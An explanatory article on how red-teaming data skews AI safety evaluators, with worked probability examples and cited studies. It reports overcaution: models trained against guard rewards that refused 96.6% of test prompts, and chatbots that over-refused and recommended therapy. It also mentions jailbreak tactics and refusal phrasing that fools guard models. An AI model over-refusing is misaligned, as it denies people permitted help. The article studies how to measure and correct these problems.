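# Selection effects in AI safety evaluators trained on adversarially collected data

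## How safety evaluators are built and where their training data comes from

A safety evaluator is a model that scores prompts, or an AI system's replies to them, for harm. Companies that run chatbots use evaluators because there is too much traffic for staff to read, and researchers use them because one experiment can produce more replies than a lab can grade by hand. Many evaluators learn from records of red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model produce harmful output to find its weaknesses. These records are unusual training data because nearly every prompt in them is an attack.

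Does an evaluator trained on attacks learn to recognise harm, or does it partly learn to treat answering as a sign of harm and refusing as a sign of safety? If so, how inaccurate are its safety figures, and how can they be corrected?

### Kinds of evaluator and their uses

A guard model is a classifier trained to label prompts or replies as harmful or harmless. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a fairly typical recent one. The team further trained small general language models (0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters) on labelled examples. Qwen3Guard labels each prompt or reply as safe, controversial or unsafe and gives a category of harm. For replies, it also labels whether the reply is a refusal.

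A judge is a general language model that is given grading instructions and a reply to grade, so it needs no training of its own. A preference model learns from people's choices between two replies to the same prompt, and gives each reply a single score. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) trained a preference model on red-teamers' choices of the more harmful reply.

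Developers use evaluators to filter traffic, score tests and supply rewards in training. Any of the three kinds can in principle do any of these jobs, though judges mostly score tests and preference models mostly supply rewards.

When an evaluator filters live traffic, its mistakes affect customers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expected the cybersecurity classifiers on its 2026 model Fable 5.1 to keep blocking some benign or borderline uses, and accepted this to get a wider safety margin. In biology, the company started with a very broad classifier so that it could release the earlier Fable 5 sooner. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes how the company then rewrote the classifier's rules to specify in detail which benign uses to allow.

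To test a model, developers run a fixed set of prompts through it and have an evaluator grade the replies. OpenAI, for example, used language-model judges to check whether GPT-5's replies broke its content policies. When the prompts are attacks, the main figure reported is usually the attack success rate, the share of attack prompts for which an evaluator labels the tested model's answer harmful. Test prompts tend to be hard on purpose. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI built its test set around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and cautioned that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Its tests of GPT-6 Astra included challenging requests from production and from human red-teaming.

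The third use, as a reward, has the most direct effect on how a model behaves. The Qwen Team trained a 4-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 whenever Qwen3Guard labelled both its reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. With the model's visible reasoning switched off, its refusal rate in testing rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The team then tried a reward based on a helpfulness score from a separate model, capped at −10 for unsafe output and −5 for refusals. The refusal rate was 5.3%, and a second guard model still rated 98.1% of replies safe. Refusals are nearly always harmless, so even a perfect guard model would push a model towards refusing if only harmlessness were rewarded. A guard model that also mistook harmless answers for harmful ones would strengthen that effect.

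### Why red-teaming records became training data

A classifier needs examples of the content it is meant to catch, but such content is rare in ordinary use. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, sampled user prompts at OpenAI and found self-harm in 0.04% and hateful threats in 0.017%. At the lower rate, finding a thousand examples by random sampling would take nearly six million prompts.

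More recent figures are also far below 1%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.05% show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for a subtler danger, that the exchange might distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to act against their own values. It found severe potential for this in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The three studies count different things (prompts, messages, conversations), and a broader definition of harm would raise all the numbers, but probably not enough to make random sampling a cheap way to build a dataset.

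A company with live traffic can search it selectively. Markov and colleagues used their current classifier to select prompts that it scored as likely violations or classified with low confidence, which found up to 22 times more undesired content than random sampling. Outsiders have mostly lacked live traffic to search, but they can collect data by red-teaming. The practice began in military war-gaming, where one team played the enemy, and spread to cybersecurity before AI developers adopted it. It is a useful source of data because a person trying to get a harmful reply produces relevant examples far more often than an ordinary user does. Red-teaming by hand is expensive, which gives others a reason to reuse examples that are already public.

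Developers of newer datasets use language models to write much of the material, but they still deliberately seek harmful examples. The Qwen Team assembled over 1.19 million examples for Qwen3Guard. To get prompts, it had models write variations on seed examples for each category of harm, sometimes around a supplied keyword such as the name of an explosive. Unsafe replies were harder to get because models with safety training rarely give them, so the team generated these with base models, which lack that training. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels.

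*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a guard model of the same name and the dataset built for it, WildGuardMix. This widely used dataset is also mostly synthetic. Of the 86,759 items in its training portion, 1,888 are prompts from real conversations with chatbots, and 9,491 come from older datasets written by human annotators, including Anthropic's red-team attacks. Language models generated the rest. They based the adversarial prompts on jailbreak tactics (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) that the researchers had extracted from real users' attempts.

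### Three questions about one exchange

An evaluator might judge any of three things about a prompt and its reply: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the model engaged (answered the substance of the prompt instead of refusing), or whether the reply is harmful. These judgments are often related, as when a harmful request gets a harmless refusal or an ordinary request gets an ordinary answer, but one does not always predict the others.

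- *Harmless prompt, refusal.* Rao and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a running program, and gets a refusal to discuss violence. This is over-refusal. Both the refusal and a correct answer are harmless, so a label for harm in the reply cannot tell them apart.
- *Harmful prompt, engagement, harmless reply.* A user asks how to poison a colleague, and the model asks about the quarrel and suggests ways of settling it. A cruder version appears in *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a benchmark for testing harm evaluators, which includes replies that open with "Sure, here is" and then supply nothing harmful.
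- *Harmful prompt, refusal wording, harmful reply.* The model apologises, says it cannot help, and then gives the instructions anyway. In substance it has engaged.
- *Harmless prompt, harmful reply.* One red-teamer asked a model whether long use of a mobile phone would affect their eyesight. The English answer said that it certainly would, and added that going blind now would save trouble later.

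Published safety evaluations do not all measure the same thing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model with downloadable weights, uses a judge to classify refusals: Beam refused or changed direction on 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. These rates measure how often the model engaged with requests, not how much harm its remaining replies to harmful requests contained. The classifier that comes with HarmBench, a standard benchmark for attacks, is meant to detect harm in the reply itself. Its instructions, which *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) reproduces, include the rule that "Benign or supportive generations do not count." Whether a classifier follows such a rule in practice has to be tested.

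Harm in the reply also seems to be the hardest of the three labels to agree on. When three people independently labelled each exchange in WildGuardMix's test set, their agreement beyond chance (Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.72 on refusal, 0.55 on harm in the prompt and 0.50 on harm in the reply. On a sample of the training data, GPT-4's labels matched the human majority 95% of the time on refusal, 92% on harm in the prompt and 82% on harm in the reply. So the label that matters most for safety is the noisiest, and the same exchanges also show engagement, which is much easier to see.

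### Measuring an evaluator's errors

Suppose that an evaluator grades 10,000 replies, of which 100 are harmful. The numbers here are invented, but the evaluator is a respectable one.

| | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless replies | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of cases that are harmful, here 1%. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the evaluator labels harmful, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it labels harmful, here 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of cases labelled harmful that are in fact harmful, here 90 out of 585, or about 15%.

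Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the evaluator. With recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*,

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

For the same evaluator, with the same *r* and *f*, precision rises to about 95% on a test set in which half the replies are harmful. At a base rate of one in 10,000, fewer than one flag in 500 would be correct. OpenAI compares this to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Precision on a red-team test set is therefore a poor predictor of how the evaluator would do on ordinary traffic.

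An evaluator's labels for one property can be a poor substitute for labels of another. Llama Guard 2, an open guard model from Meta, labels harm but not refusal. Rao and colleagues tested it on replies to prompts, most of which look dangerous but are not. It scored 90.8 for detecting harmful replies on F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are. They then inferred refusals from its harm labels, counting every "safe" reply as a refusal and every "unsafe" one as compliance. Its F1 for detecting refusals was 64.1, compared with 98.1 for GPT-4, which they had asked about refusal directly.

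In that experiment, the researchers imposed the substitution on Llama Guard 2. A classifier can also learn one by itself through a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it, and that fails elsewhere. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) make this distinction for apologies and similar phrases, which are good evidence that a reply is a refusal but do not establish whether it is harmful, because the same reply can contain both a refusal and harmful content.

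### What passes from one dataset to the next

The best account of the shared origins of evaluators and datasets is *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets. Twelve had created their own datasets, and ten had reused existing ones. Some reused a dataset because little else was available at the time. Others wanted a fair comparison with earlier papers, which is a good scientific reason but also keeps old datasets in circulation.

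Interviewees who reused data generally adopted its definition of harm. Two drew their harmful instructions from AdvBench, a 2023 collection, and a third took questions from BeaverTails, along with its 14 categories of harm. Interviewees sometimes objected to particular items but rarely challenged the underlying definitions. One removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because the labels did not match his understanding of copyright violation.

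Some datasets also inherit their definitions of harm from older classifiers. One interviewee ran OpenAI's Moderation API, a public harm classifier, over a set of conversations to find adversarial prompts, then kept only the prompts whose replies Llama Guard labelled harmful. If Llama Guard misjudged a reply, that example would either be left out of the dataset or enter it with the wrong label. Another interviewee relied on a classifier from an earlier project, Bot Adversarial Dialogue, and said the work had inherited that project's definition of toxicity.

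Twenty-two interviews cannot show how common these practices are. Fifteen participants were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the study provides little evidence about what large companies do in private. But published methods fit the study's description. Rao and colleagues used the Moderation API to label the real conversations in WildGuardMix. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) presents a guard model whose developers mapped the labels of older datasets onto a single new scheme. As late as October 2026, *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) introduced a guard model in three versions, each trained on one existing dataset (ToxicChat, WildGuardMix or Aegis 2.0).

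The inherited definitions are inconsistent. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* that existing datasets cover only parts of the risk and use inconsistent categories. The Qwen Team found that WildGuard matched one public benchmark's labels well but was far too strict by the standards of another.

Some of the disagreement comes from the labellers themselves. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' interviewees had trouble labelling replies that start with a refusal but then do harm, and replies that engage with the request but are harmless. For example, a model asked how to build a bomb might give fictional instructions that would not work. The interviewees were unsure whether to call such a reply harmful because the model had engaged with the request, or to keep that label for instructions somebody could use.

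## How selection changes what a classifier learns

A classifier trained on red-team data can learn the wrong patterns even if every label is correct, because the data leaves out nearly everything people ordinarily do with a chatbot. Economists have long had a similar problem with surveys, because respondents are not a random sample of the population. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, brought the problem into machine learning and worked out when missing examples harm a classifier.

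Each example has features *x* and a label *y*. For a safety evaluator, *x* is whatever the model can read of the prompt and the reply, and *y* records whether the reply is harmful. Zadrozny adds a third variable, *S*, which is 1 if the example enters the dataset and 0 if it does not. The developer has only the examples with *S* = 1. However good the training, the classifier therefore estimates

P(harmful | *x*, *S* = 1).

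The people who use a classifier want P(harmful | *x*), the probability that an exchange with features *x* is harmful, whether or not anyone would have collected that exchange.

Bayes' theorem links the two. Among exchanges with features *x*, the share that are harmful and also enter the dataset is P(*S* = 1 | *x*, harmful) × P(harmful | *x*), and the same holds with "harmless" in place of "harmful". Dividing the one by the other gives the odds of harm. (A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 90% means odds of 9 to 1.)

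odds in the dataset = odds in the population × P(*S* = 1 | *x*, harmful) / P(*S* = 1 | *x*, harmless)

The last fraction, the selection ratio, is how many times more likely a harmful exchange is to enter the dataset than a harmless one with the same features. If the ratio is 1 for every *x*, the classifier learns the right odds. If it is some other constant, all the odds are wrong by the same factor. If it varies with *x*, a feature can look like a sign of harm merely because of how the data was collected.

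### Base rates, features and gaps

Medical researchers often recruit equal numbers of people with and without a rare disease. In such a case-control study, selection depends only on the label. Patients in the study should resemble patients outside it, and healthy volunteers should resemble healthy people generally, so only the base rate changes, and the selection ratio is the same for every *x*.

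Selection can also change what the members of a class look like. Most harmless replies in a red-team dataset may be refusals, while most harmless replies in ordinary use are answers. If so, a classifier that learns to recognise the dataset's harmless replies has learned to recognise a kind that is unusual in ordinary use.

In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how much such a difference can reduce a classifier's performance. They labelled about 10,000 prompts from real users of a chatbot, then trained the same small language model twice, once on half of these prompts and once on six older toxicity datasets combined. On the other half of the prompts, the model trained on the older datasets had a recall of 37.2% and a precision of 50.2%, while the model trained on chatbot prompts had 68.7% and 75.9%. The gap in recall was wider for jailbreak prompts, at 5.1% against 83.5%.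 Lin and colleagues attribute these gaps to style, because people state their views outright on social media but ask questions and give instructions when using a chatbot. The datasets probably differed in their base rates too, but a different base rate alone would normally raise either recall or precision at the expense of the other, and here both were lower with the older datasets.

The most serious problem is a gap, meaning a combination of features that never enters the dataset. For such a combination, P(*S* = 1 | *x*) is zero and the selection ratio is undefined. Importance weights, which make under-represented examples count for more, cannot help because there are no examples to weight. The classifier will still score exchanges with these features, but it will extrapolate the scores from other kinds of exchanges.

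Red-teaming tends to cause all three problems at once. It raises the share of harmful replies, fills the harmless class with refusals, and, if nobody adds other data, leaves out ordinary questions with ordinary answers.

### Correcting for a changed base rate

A changed base rate is the easiest of these to repair, since nobody has to retrain the classifier. Write *b* for the share of harmful replies in the training data and *b*′ for their share in the population where the classifier will work. Write *L*(*x*) for how many times commoner the features *x* are among harmful replies than among harmless ones. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of harm in the training data are

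*b*/(1 − *b*) × *L*(*x*).

Suppose that harmful replies look the same in both places, and that harmless ones do too. Then *L*(*x*) does not change, and the odds in use are

*b*′/(1 − *b*′) × *L*(*x*).

Dividing the second expression by the first removes *L*(*x*), which leaves

corrected odds = classifier's odds × [*b*′/(1 − *b*′)] / [*b*/(1 − *b*)].

Suppose an evaluator trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies gives a reply a 90% probability of harm, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of replies in use are harmful, the correction factor is 1/99. Multiplying the odds by this factor gives 9 to 99, a probability of about 8.3%.

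Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, correct for a change in base rates by multiplying each class's probability by the ratio of its new base rate to its old one, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. This works for any number of classes. They tested the correction on artificial data, with a neural network trained on two classes of equal size. When one class made up only 10% of the test cases, the network classified 90.1% of cases correctly without the correction and 94.0% with it. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved an equivalent formula for two classes.

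The correction multiplies every exchange's odds by the same number, so it never changes which of two replies the classifier rates as more harmful. It is equivalent to moving the classifier's threshold for flagging.

Correcting a classifier for a population with a different base rate also rests on a strong assumption. Elkan assumes that only the base rate differs between the two populations. Saerens and colleagues assume that whoever built the training set chose examples by label and never by features. Red-teamers do nearly the opposite, because they choose the prompt, which is a feature, before there is any reply to label.

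### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and the classifier is deliberately crude. A red team sends 1,000 attacks to a model. The model refuses 600, and all the refusals are harmless. It answers the other 400, and 360 of those answers are harmful. The remaining 40 are harmless, perhaps because they give general safety advice.

Suppose a classifier trained on these records learns the rule "engaged means harmful". Most developers would be pleased with its results. It correctly labels all 360 harmful replies and the 600 refusals, for an accuracy of 96% (960 of 1,000 records). Its precision is 90% (360 of 400 flags), its recall is 100%, and its false positive rate is 6.25% (40 of 640 harmless replies).

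The same model also serves the public. In 100,000 exchanges of ordinary use, it receives the same 1,000 attacks, gives the same replies, and also receives 99,000 benign prompts. It answers 98,000 of these harmlessly and needlessly refuses the other 1,000.

| Prompt and response | Harmful replies | Harmless replies | In the red-team set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, engaged | 360 | 40 | Yes |
| Attack, refused | 0 | 600 | Yes |
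| Benign prompt, engaged | 0 | 98,000 | No |
| Benign prompt, refused | 0 | 1,000 | No |

The rule now flags 98,400 replies, of which 360 are harmful, so its precision is about 0.37%. Since 0.36% of all replies are harmful, a flagged reply is barely more likely to be harmful than one picked at random.

A careful developer would have expected precision to fall, because harmful replies are 36% of the red-team set but only 0.36% of ordinary use. The obvious way to estimate the fall is to correct the odds for the difference in base rates. In the red-team set, the odds of harm for an engaged reply are 360 to 40, or 9. The base-rate odds are 360/640 in the red-team set and 360/99,640 in ordinary use, so the correction factor is 640/99,640, or about 0.0064. The corrected odds are about 0.058, or a probability of about 5.5%. This is much closer to the true precision than 90% is, but still about 15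 times too high.

| | Red-team set | Ordinary use, predicted by correcting the base rate | Ordinary use, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Recall | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 6.25% | 6.25% | 98.4% |
| Precision | 90% | 5.5% | 0.37% |

The error comes entirely from the false positive rate. The correction assumes that the rule still flags 6.25% of harmless replies in ordinary use. It flags 98,040 out of 99,640, or 98.4%, because nearly all harmless replies there are helpful answers to benign prompts, a kind of reply the red team never sampled.

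The same result also follows from the selection ratio. Every harmful reply entered the dataset. Of the 99,640 harmless replies, 640 entered, or one in 156, so the base-rate correction divides the odds of harm by 156. But of the 98,040 harmless replies in which the model engaged, only 40 entered, so the correct divisor for an engaged reply is 2,451.

The problem is worse if the developer does not know the base rate in ordinary use. Saerens and colleagues describe a standard way to estimate it, which takes the share of new cases that the classifier flags and corrects it for the classifier's known error rates. Here the rule flags 98.4% of replies. With a recall of 100% and an assumed false positive rate of 6.25%, the estimated base rate is (0.984 − 0.0625)/(1 − 0.0625), or about 98%. The developer would conclude that almost every reply the public receives is harmful. Saerens and colleagues also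 propose an iterative method, which did better than the standard one in their tests, but it gives the same 98% for a rule this simple.

One attempt to relax the assumption, *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier*, treats each class as a mixture of subclasses and re-estimates each subclass's share from unlabelled data. This would suit a dataset in which helpful answers to benign prompts were scarce, but the red-team set contains none, so reweighting cannot increase their share.

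A classifier that can read the prompt could learn a better rule than the crude one, which looks only at whether the model engaged. The better rule flags a reply only if the prompt is an attack and the model engaged. In ordinary use it would flag only the 400 engaged replies to attacks, with a precision of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.04%. But every prompt in the red-team set is an attack, so the two rules give identical answers on all 1,000 training examples, and nothing in the data favours the better one. Which rule a real model would learn depends on its earlier training and on which pattern is easier to pick up, and can only be determined by experiment.

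### How rare harmful prompts are in practice

The example assumes that 1% of prompts are attacks. Measured rates vary a great deal.

| Collection | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat prompts, 2023 | Toxic, mostly by human label | 7.10% |
| ToxicChat prompts, 2023 | Jailbreak attempts | 1.75% |
| WildChat prompts, 2023–24 | Flagged by at least one of two classifiers | 10.46% |
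| WildChat prompts, 2023–24 | Flagged by both classifiers | 3.73% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M prompts | Flagged by OpenAI's moderation classifier | 3.08% |
| ShareGPT prompts | Flagged by OpenAI's moderation classifier | 0.16% |
| ChatGPT replies, GPT-5.4, March 2026 | Harmful, in any of nine categories | at most 0.27% |

Lin and colleagues drew the ToxicChat prompts from two weeks of traffic to a public demonstration of Vicuna, an open chatbot. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered a much larger set of about a million conversations by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published. Neither dataset's users are a random sample of chatbot users. WildChat required no account, which may have attracted people with something to hide, and just 211 users sent one jailbreak prompt a total of 3,903 times.

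The WildChat figures are also classifier flags, not human judgments. Of the prompts that OpenAI's classifier flagged, 88.5% were sexual, so a policy that allowed erotica would give a far lower rate. But the classifier may have missed many toxic prompts in WildChat, since Lin and colleagues found that it caught only 11.7% of those in the hand-labelled part of their test set. The rate also evidently depends heavily on the population. Zhao and colleagues ran the same classifier on several other collections, and the rate was 6.05% for WildChat but 0.16% for ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had chosen to share.

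OpenAI's recent figures are for harmful replies, not harmful prompts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade replies in about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations from March 2026. Disallowed sexual content appeared in 110 of every 100,000 replies, harassment in 63 and unsafe help with self-harm in about 4. The rates for nine such categories add up to 274 per 100,000, but the total number of harmful replies would be lower if some fell into more than one category. The example's 360 per 100,000 is therefore a reasonable order of magnitude. The sample excluded business accounts, temporary chats and traffic from other companies' software, where the rates could differ.

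Anthropic's figures are less direct. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a system for blocking jailbreaks that refuses 0.05% of production traffic. That rate includes any false alarms and excludes anything the system misses. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports on an internal review of about 133 million exchanges between Claude models and contractors. A Claude model searched them for harmful biological content and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Contractors are not the public, but the case shows that a small amount of red-teaming can dominate the flagged material in a very large body of traffic.

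Datasets used to train detectors of malicious prompts often contain a large share of attacks. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) pooled 18 datasets to train and test such detectors. Of the 105,000 prompts, 47% were malicious. Some of the datasets were wholly malicious, but several were wholly benign, and the share would have been higher without them. Among the mixed datasets for which Fomin gives a breakdown, the malicious share ranged from 30% to 95.3%.

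In OpenAI's data, hard prompts seem to change the rates of different harms by different factors, so no single correction factor could convert the rates on hard prompts into production rates. Williams and colleagues list GPT-5.4's results on "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The model gave unsafe replies on harassment 21.0% of the time, about 330 times the production rate. The figure was 16.9% for graphic violence, about 1,200 times the production rate, and 6.7% for sexual content, about 60 times. On non-violent wrongdoing, the model gave no unsafe replies to the challenging prompts, although about 11 in 100,000 production replies were unsafe in this way.

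The public chat collections are two or three years old, and people use chatbots differently today. Sheahan and Carroll checked how much this matters in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026). They had recent OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, and compared the rates of bad behaviour with those in production. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of roughly three on average, which is accurate enough to distinguish a common failure from a rare one. The estimates were much less accurate for failures involving agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools. The study measured bad behaviour in replies, not the share of harmful prompts, so it supports the prompt figures only indirectly.

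The main result of the worked example does not depend on a precise base rate. If 7.1% of prompts were attacks (ToxicChat's rate) instead of 1%, and the model responded to each kind of prompt as before, the precision of "engaged means harmful" would rise from 0.37% to 2.7%. At WildChat's 10.46%, the highest rate in the table, it would be about 4%.

### When selection does no damage

Random selection is harmless, but heavily skewed selection can be too. Suppose a company collects long conversations far more often than short ones, regardless of their content, and the evaluator's input includes their length. Among conversations of any given length, the dataset then has the right proportion of harmful ones. The selection ratio is 1 at every length, and the only drawback is that the evaluator has fewer short conversations to train on.

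Zadrozny tested this kind of selection on a standard census dataset, making people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training data as older people. Age was one of the features the classifiers could use. Logistic regression, which estimates P(*y* | *x*) directly, did slightly worse than on a random sample, but the difference shrank as the training set grew. Naive Bayes, which makes the crude assumption that features are independent within each class, got worse with more of the skewed data. A support vector machine, which fits a boundary between the classes, also did worse than on a random sample, and more data did not close the gap. Decision trees did well, although Zadrozny had predicted from theory that they would be sensitive to the skew.

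Most neural guard models resemble logistic regression in this respect, since they are trained to estimate the probability of a label given the text. They are safe from selection on the prompt only if the model is flexible enough to represent the true relationship, there is enough data to learn it, and every kind of exchange has some chance of entering the dataset. A dataset made only of attacks fails the last condition because benign prompts have no chance of entering it.

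Zadrozny points out that *x* must include every variable that affected the selection, a condition that is also easy to overlook. In the worked example, the red team selected exchanges by prompt alone. With the same data and collection method, an evaluator that uses the prompt has a selection ratio of 1 for attacks and learns nothing about benign prompts, while one that ignores the prompt has a selection ratio of 2,451 for engaged replies.

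Selection is also mostly harmless when it depends only on the label. The classifier ranks replies correctly, and the odds correction fixes its probabilities. Elkan argues that changing the balance of the classes has little effect on what standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods learn, so it is usually better to train on the data as they are and adjust the threshold afterwards.

A skewed evaluator can be accurate on exchanges like those it learned from. The rule "engaged means harmful" is 96% accurate on that red team's records, and it would do about as well on new attacks of the same kind against the same model. It would do worse on a model that had learned to engage with attacks harmlessly.

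The crude rule is also easier to prevent than the example may suggest. If the developer added 320 ordinary prompts with ordinary answers to the 1,000 attacks, only half of the engaged replies would be harmful. A classifier that judged by engagement alone would then be right about only half of those replies, and training would favour a rule that took account of the prompt. Developers who mix in even a modest amount of ordinary conversation are therefore unlikely to end up with the rule in its pure form, though a weaker tendency to judge by engagement could easily remain.

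## Engagement as a sign of harm

The argument that evaluators trained on red-team data lean towards treating engagement as a sign of harm has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Red-team data contain few harmless replies in which the model engaged with the prompt.
2. Training rewards a classifier for using any feature that predicts the label.
3. Engagement is such a feature.
4. So the classifier gives harmless engaged replies a higher harm score than they deserve.

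The evidence about the data is good, but the evidence that trained evaluators mark down harmless engagement is thinner and mixed.

### Few harmless answers to harmful prompts

Feng and colleagues counted each combination of refusal and harm labels among replies to harmful prompts in two training sets, WildGuardMix and GR-Train. GR-Train is the training set of GuardReasoner, a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

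| Reply to a harmful prompt | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, labelled harmless | 10,651 (50.0%) | 19,636 (45.6%) |
| Engaged, labelled harmless | 2,294 (10.8%) | 2,833 (6.6%) |
| Engaged, labelled harmful | 8,341 (39.2%) | 20,491 (47.6%) |
| Refused, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 (0.3%) |
| Total | 21,286 | 43,074 |

Most but not all engaged replies are harmful: 78% in WildGuardMix and 88% in GR-Train. The invented red-team set in the worked example used a similar share, 90%.

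Careful partial answers are scarce because of how developers make the data. Safety-trained models tend to refuse harmful prompts, and the models without safety training that supply harmful replies are also unlikely to produce many careful partial answers. Developers can add such answers if they notice the gap. Aegis 2.0 added 5,200 synthetic safe replies, many of which offered other help, explained the danger or redirected the conversation.

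WildGuardMix also contains replies to harmless prompts, which the audit leaves out. Harmless answers are presumably common among those replies, so the full dataset gives a guard model examples of ordinary answers to ordinary questions, but few examples of harmless answers to harmful prompts. The first premise holds for replies to harmful prompts, so the conclusion should be limited to those replies.

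### What training does with the pattern

Guard models usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct label. On the WildGuardMix replies in the table, a classifier that gave every reply the same 39% probability of harm would have a loss of 0.97 bits per reply. If its prediction instead depended on whether the reply is a refusal, the loss on refusals would be zero, because all of them are harmless. The loss on engaged replies, which make up half the total, would be 0.75 bits each, so the average would fall to 0.38 bits. That one feature removes about 61% of the loss in WildGuardMix and about 69% in GR-Train.

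Refusals are also easy to detect. Feng and colleagues tested five guard models that report refusal and harm separately. On WildGuardMix's test set the five found at least 98% of the refusals, but only 67% to 81% of the harmful replies. (They also mistook between 10% and 19% of engaged replies for refusals.)

Still, the second premise is too strong. Training rewards a feature only for what it adds to the features a classifier already uses. A guard model that detected harmful content perfectly would gain nothing from using engagement as well. Real guard models miss a fifth to a third of harmful replies, so engagement could help them. But the rule "engaged means harmful" mislabels 2,294 of the WildGuardMix replies, and training pushes the classifier to find whatever distinguishes those replies.

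The resulting bias probably appears mainly when the content of an engaged reply leaves the classifier unsure. In those cases, the training data push it toward estimating about a 78% chance that the reply is harmful. That estimate is too high for replies from models that have learned to answer risky prompts safely.

In the table, refusal predicts harmlessness almost perfectly (100% in WildGuardMix, 99.4% in GR-Train), while engagement predicts harm much less well. This suggests that a guard model trained on these data is more likely to learn to treat refusals as harmless than to treat engagement as harmful. Adding refusal phrases to harmful replies does cause many guard models to label them harmless.

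### Anthropic's 2022 preference models

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) paid workers to chat with Anthropic's models. At each turn the worker chose one of two possible replies, and the conversation continued from there. Workers collecting helpfulness data asked for help with a task and chose the more helpful and honest reply, while red-teamers tried to provoke harmful output and chose the more harmful reply. Helpfulness conversations therefore tended to improve as they went on, and red-team conversations tended to get worse. The researchers wanted this because it let workers fully explore how a model could be tricked.

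The first round produced about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-team comparisons. Later rounds added 74,000 more for helpfulness but only 2,000 for red-teaming. The researchers trained preference models on the data and used the models' scores as the reward for training chatbots.

Earlier in the project, many of these chatbots gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, and would recommend therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure at all. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness, and they traced this to the data. A chatbot could probably get a very good score on a red-team prompt by replying "I can't answer that", and to do so it only had to learn to recognise harmful requests. Because workers kept choosing the worse reply, later turns also never showed what a sophisticated response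 to a harmful request would look like. The researchers had hoped for a "hostage negotiator", a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it.

The reward scores fit this account. The chatbot's harmlessness scores were in the upper tail of the comparison data, where the preference model had few examples to learn from. Its helpfulness scores stayed within the usual range.

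But Anthropic did not test this explanation experimentally, since it did not collect a matching dataset with the opposite instruction. The researchers partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, which would have helped whatever the cause. They recommended that others have workers choose the better reply, but in early trials, some workers who had to provoke harm while picking the least harmful reply got confused and made errors.

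The same paper reports a less noticed but more telling result: preference models trained mainly on either helpfulness or red-team comparisons did much worse than chance on the other kind. A model trained mainly on red-team comparisons must therefore have preferred the less helpful of two replies to ordinary requests well over half the time. This is fairly direct evidence that red-team data can teach an evaluator to mark down harmless help. It does not show that the evaluator penalizes engagement itself, because the less helpful reply need not have been a refusal. Models trained on a mixture of both kinds did well on both, and the larger ones were much less sensitive to the proportions.

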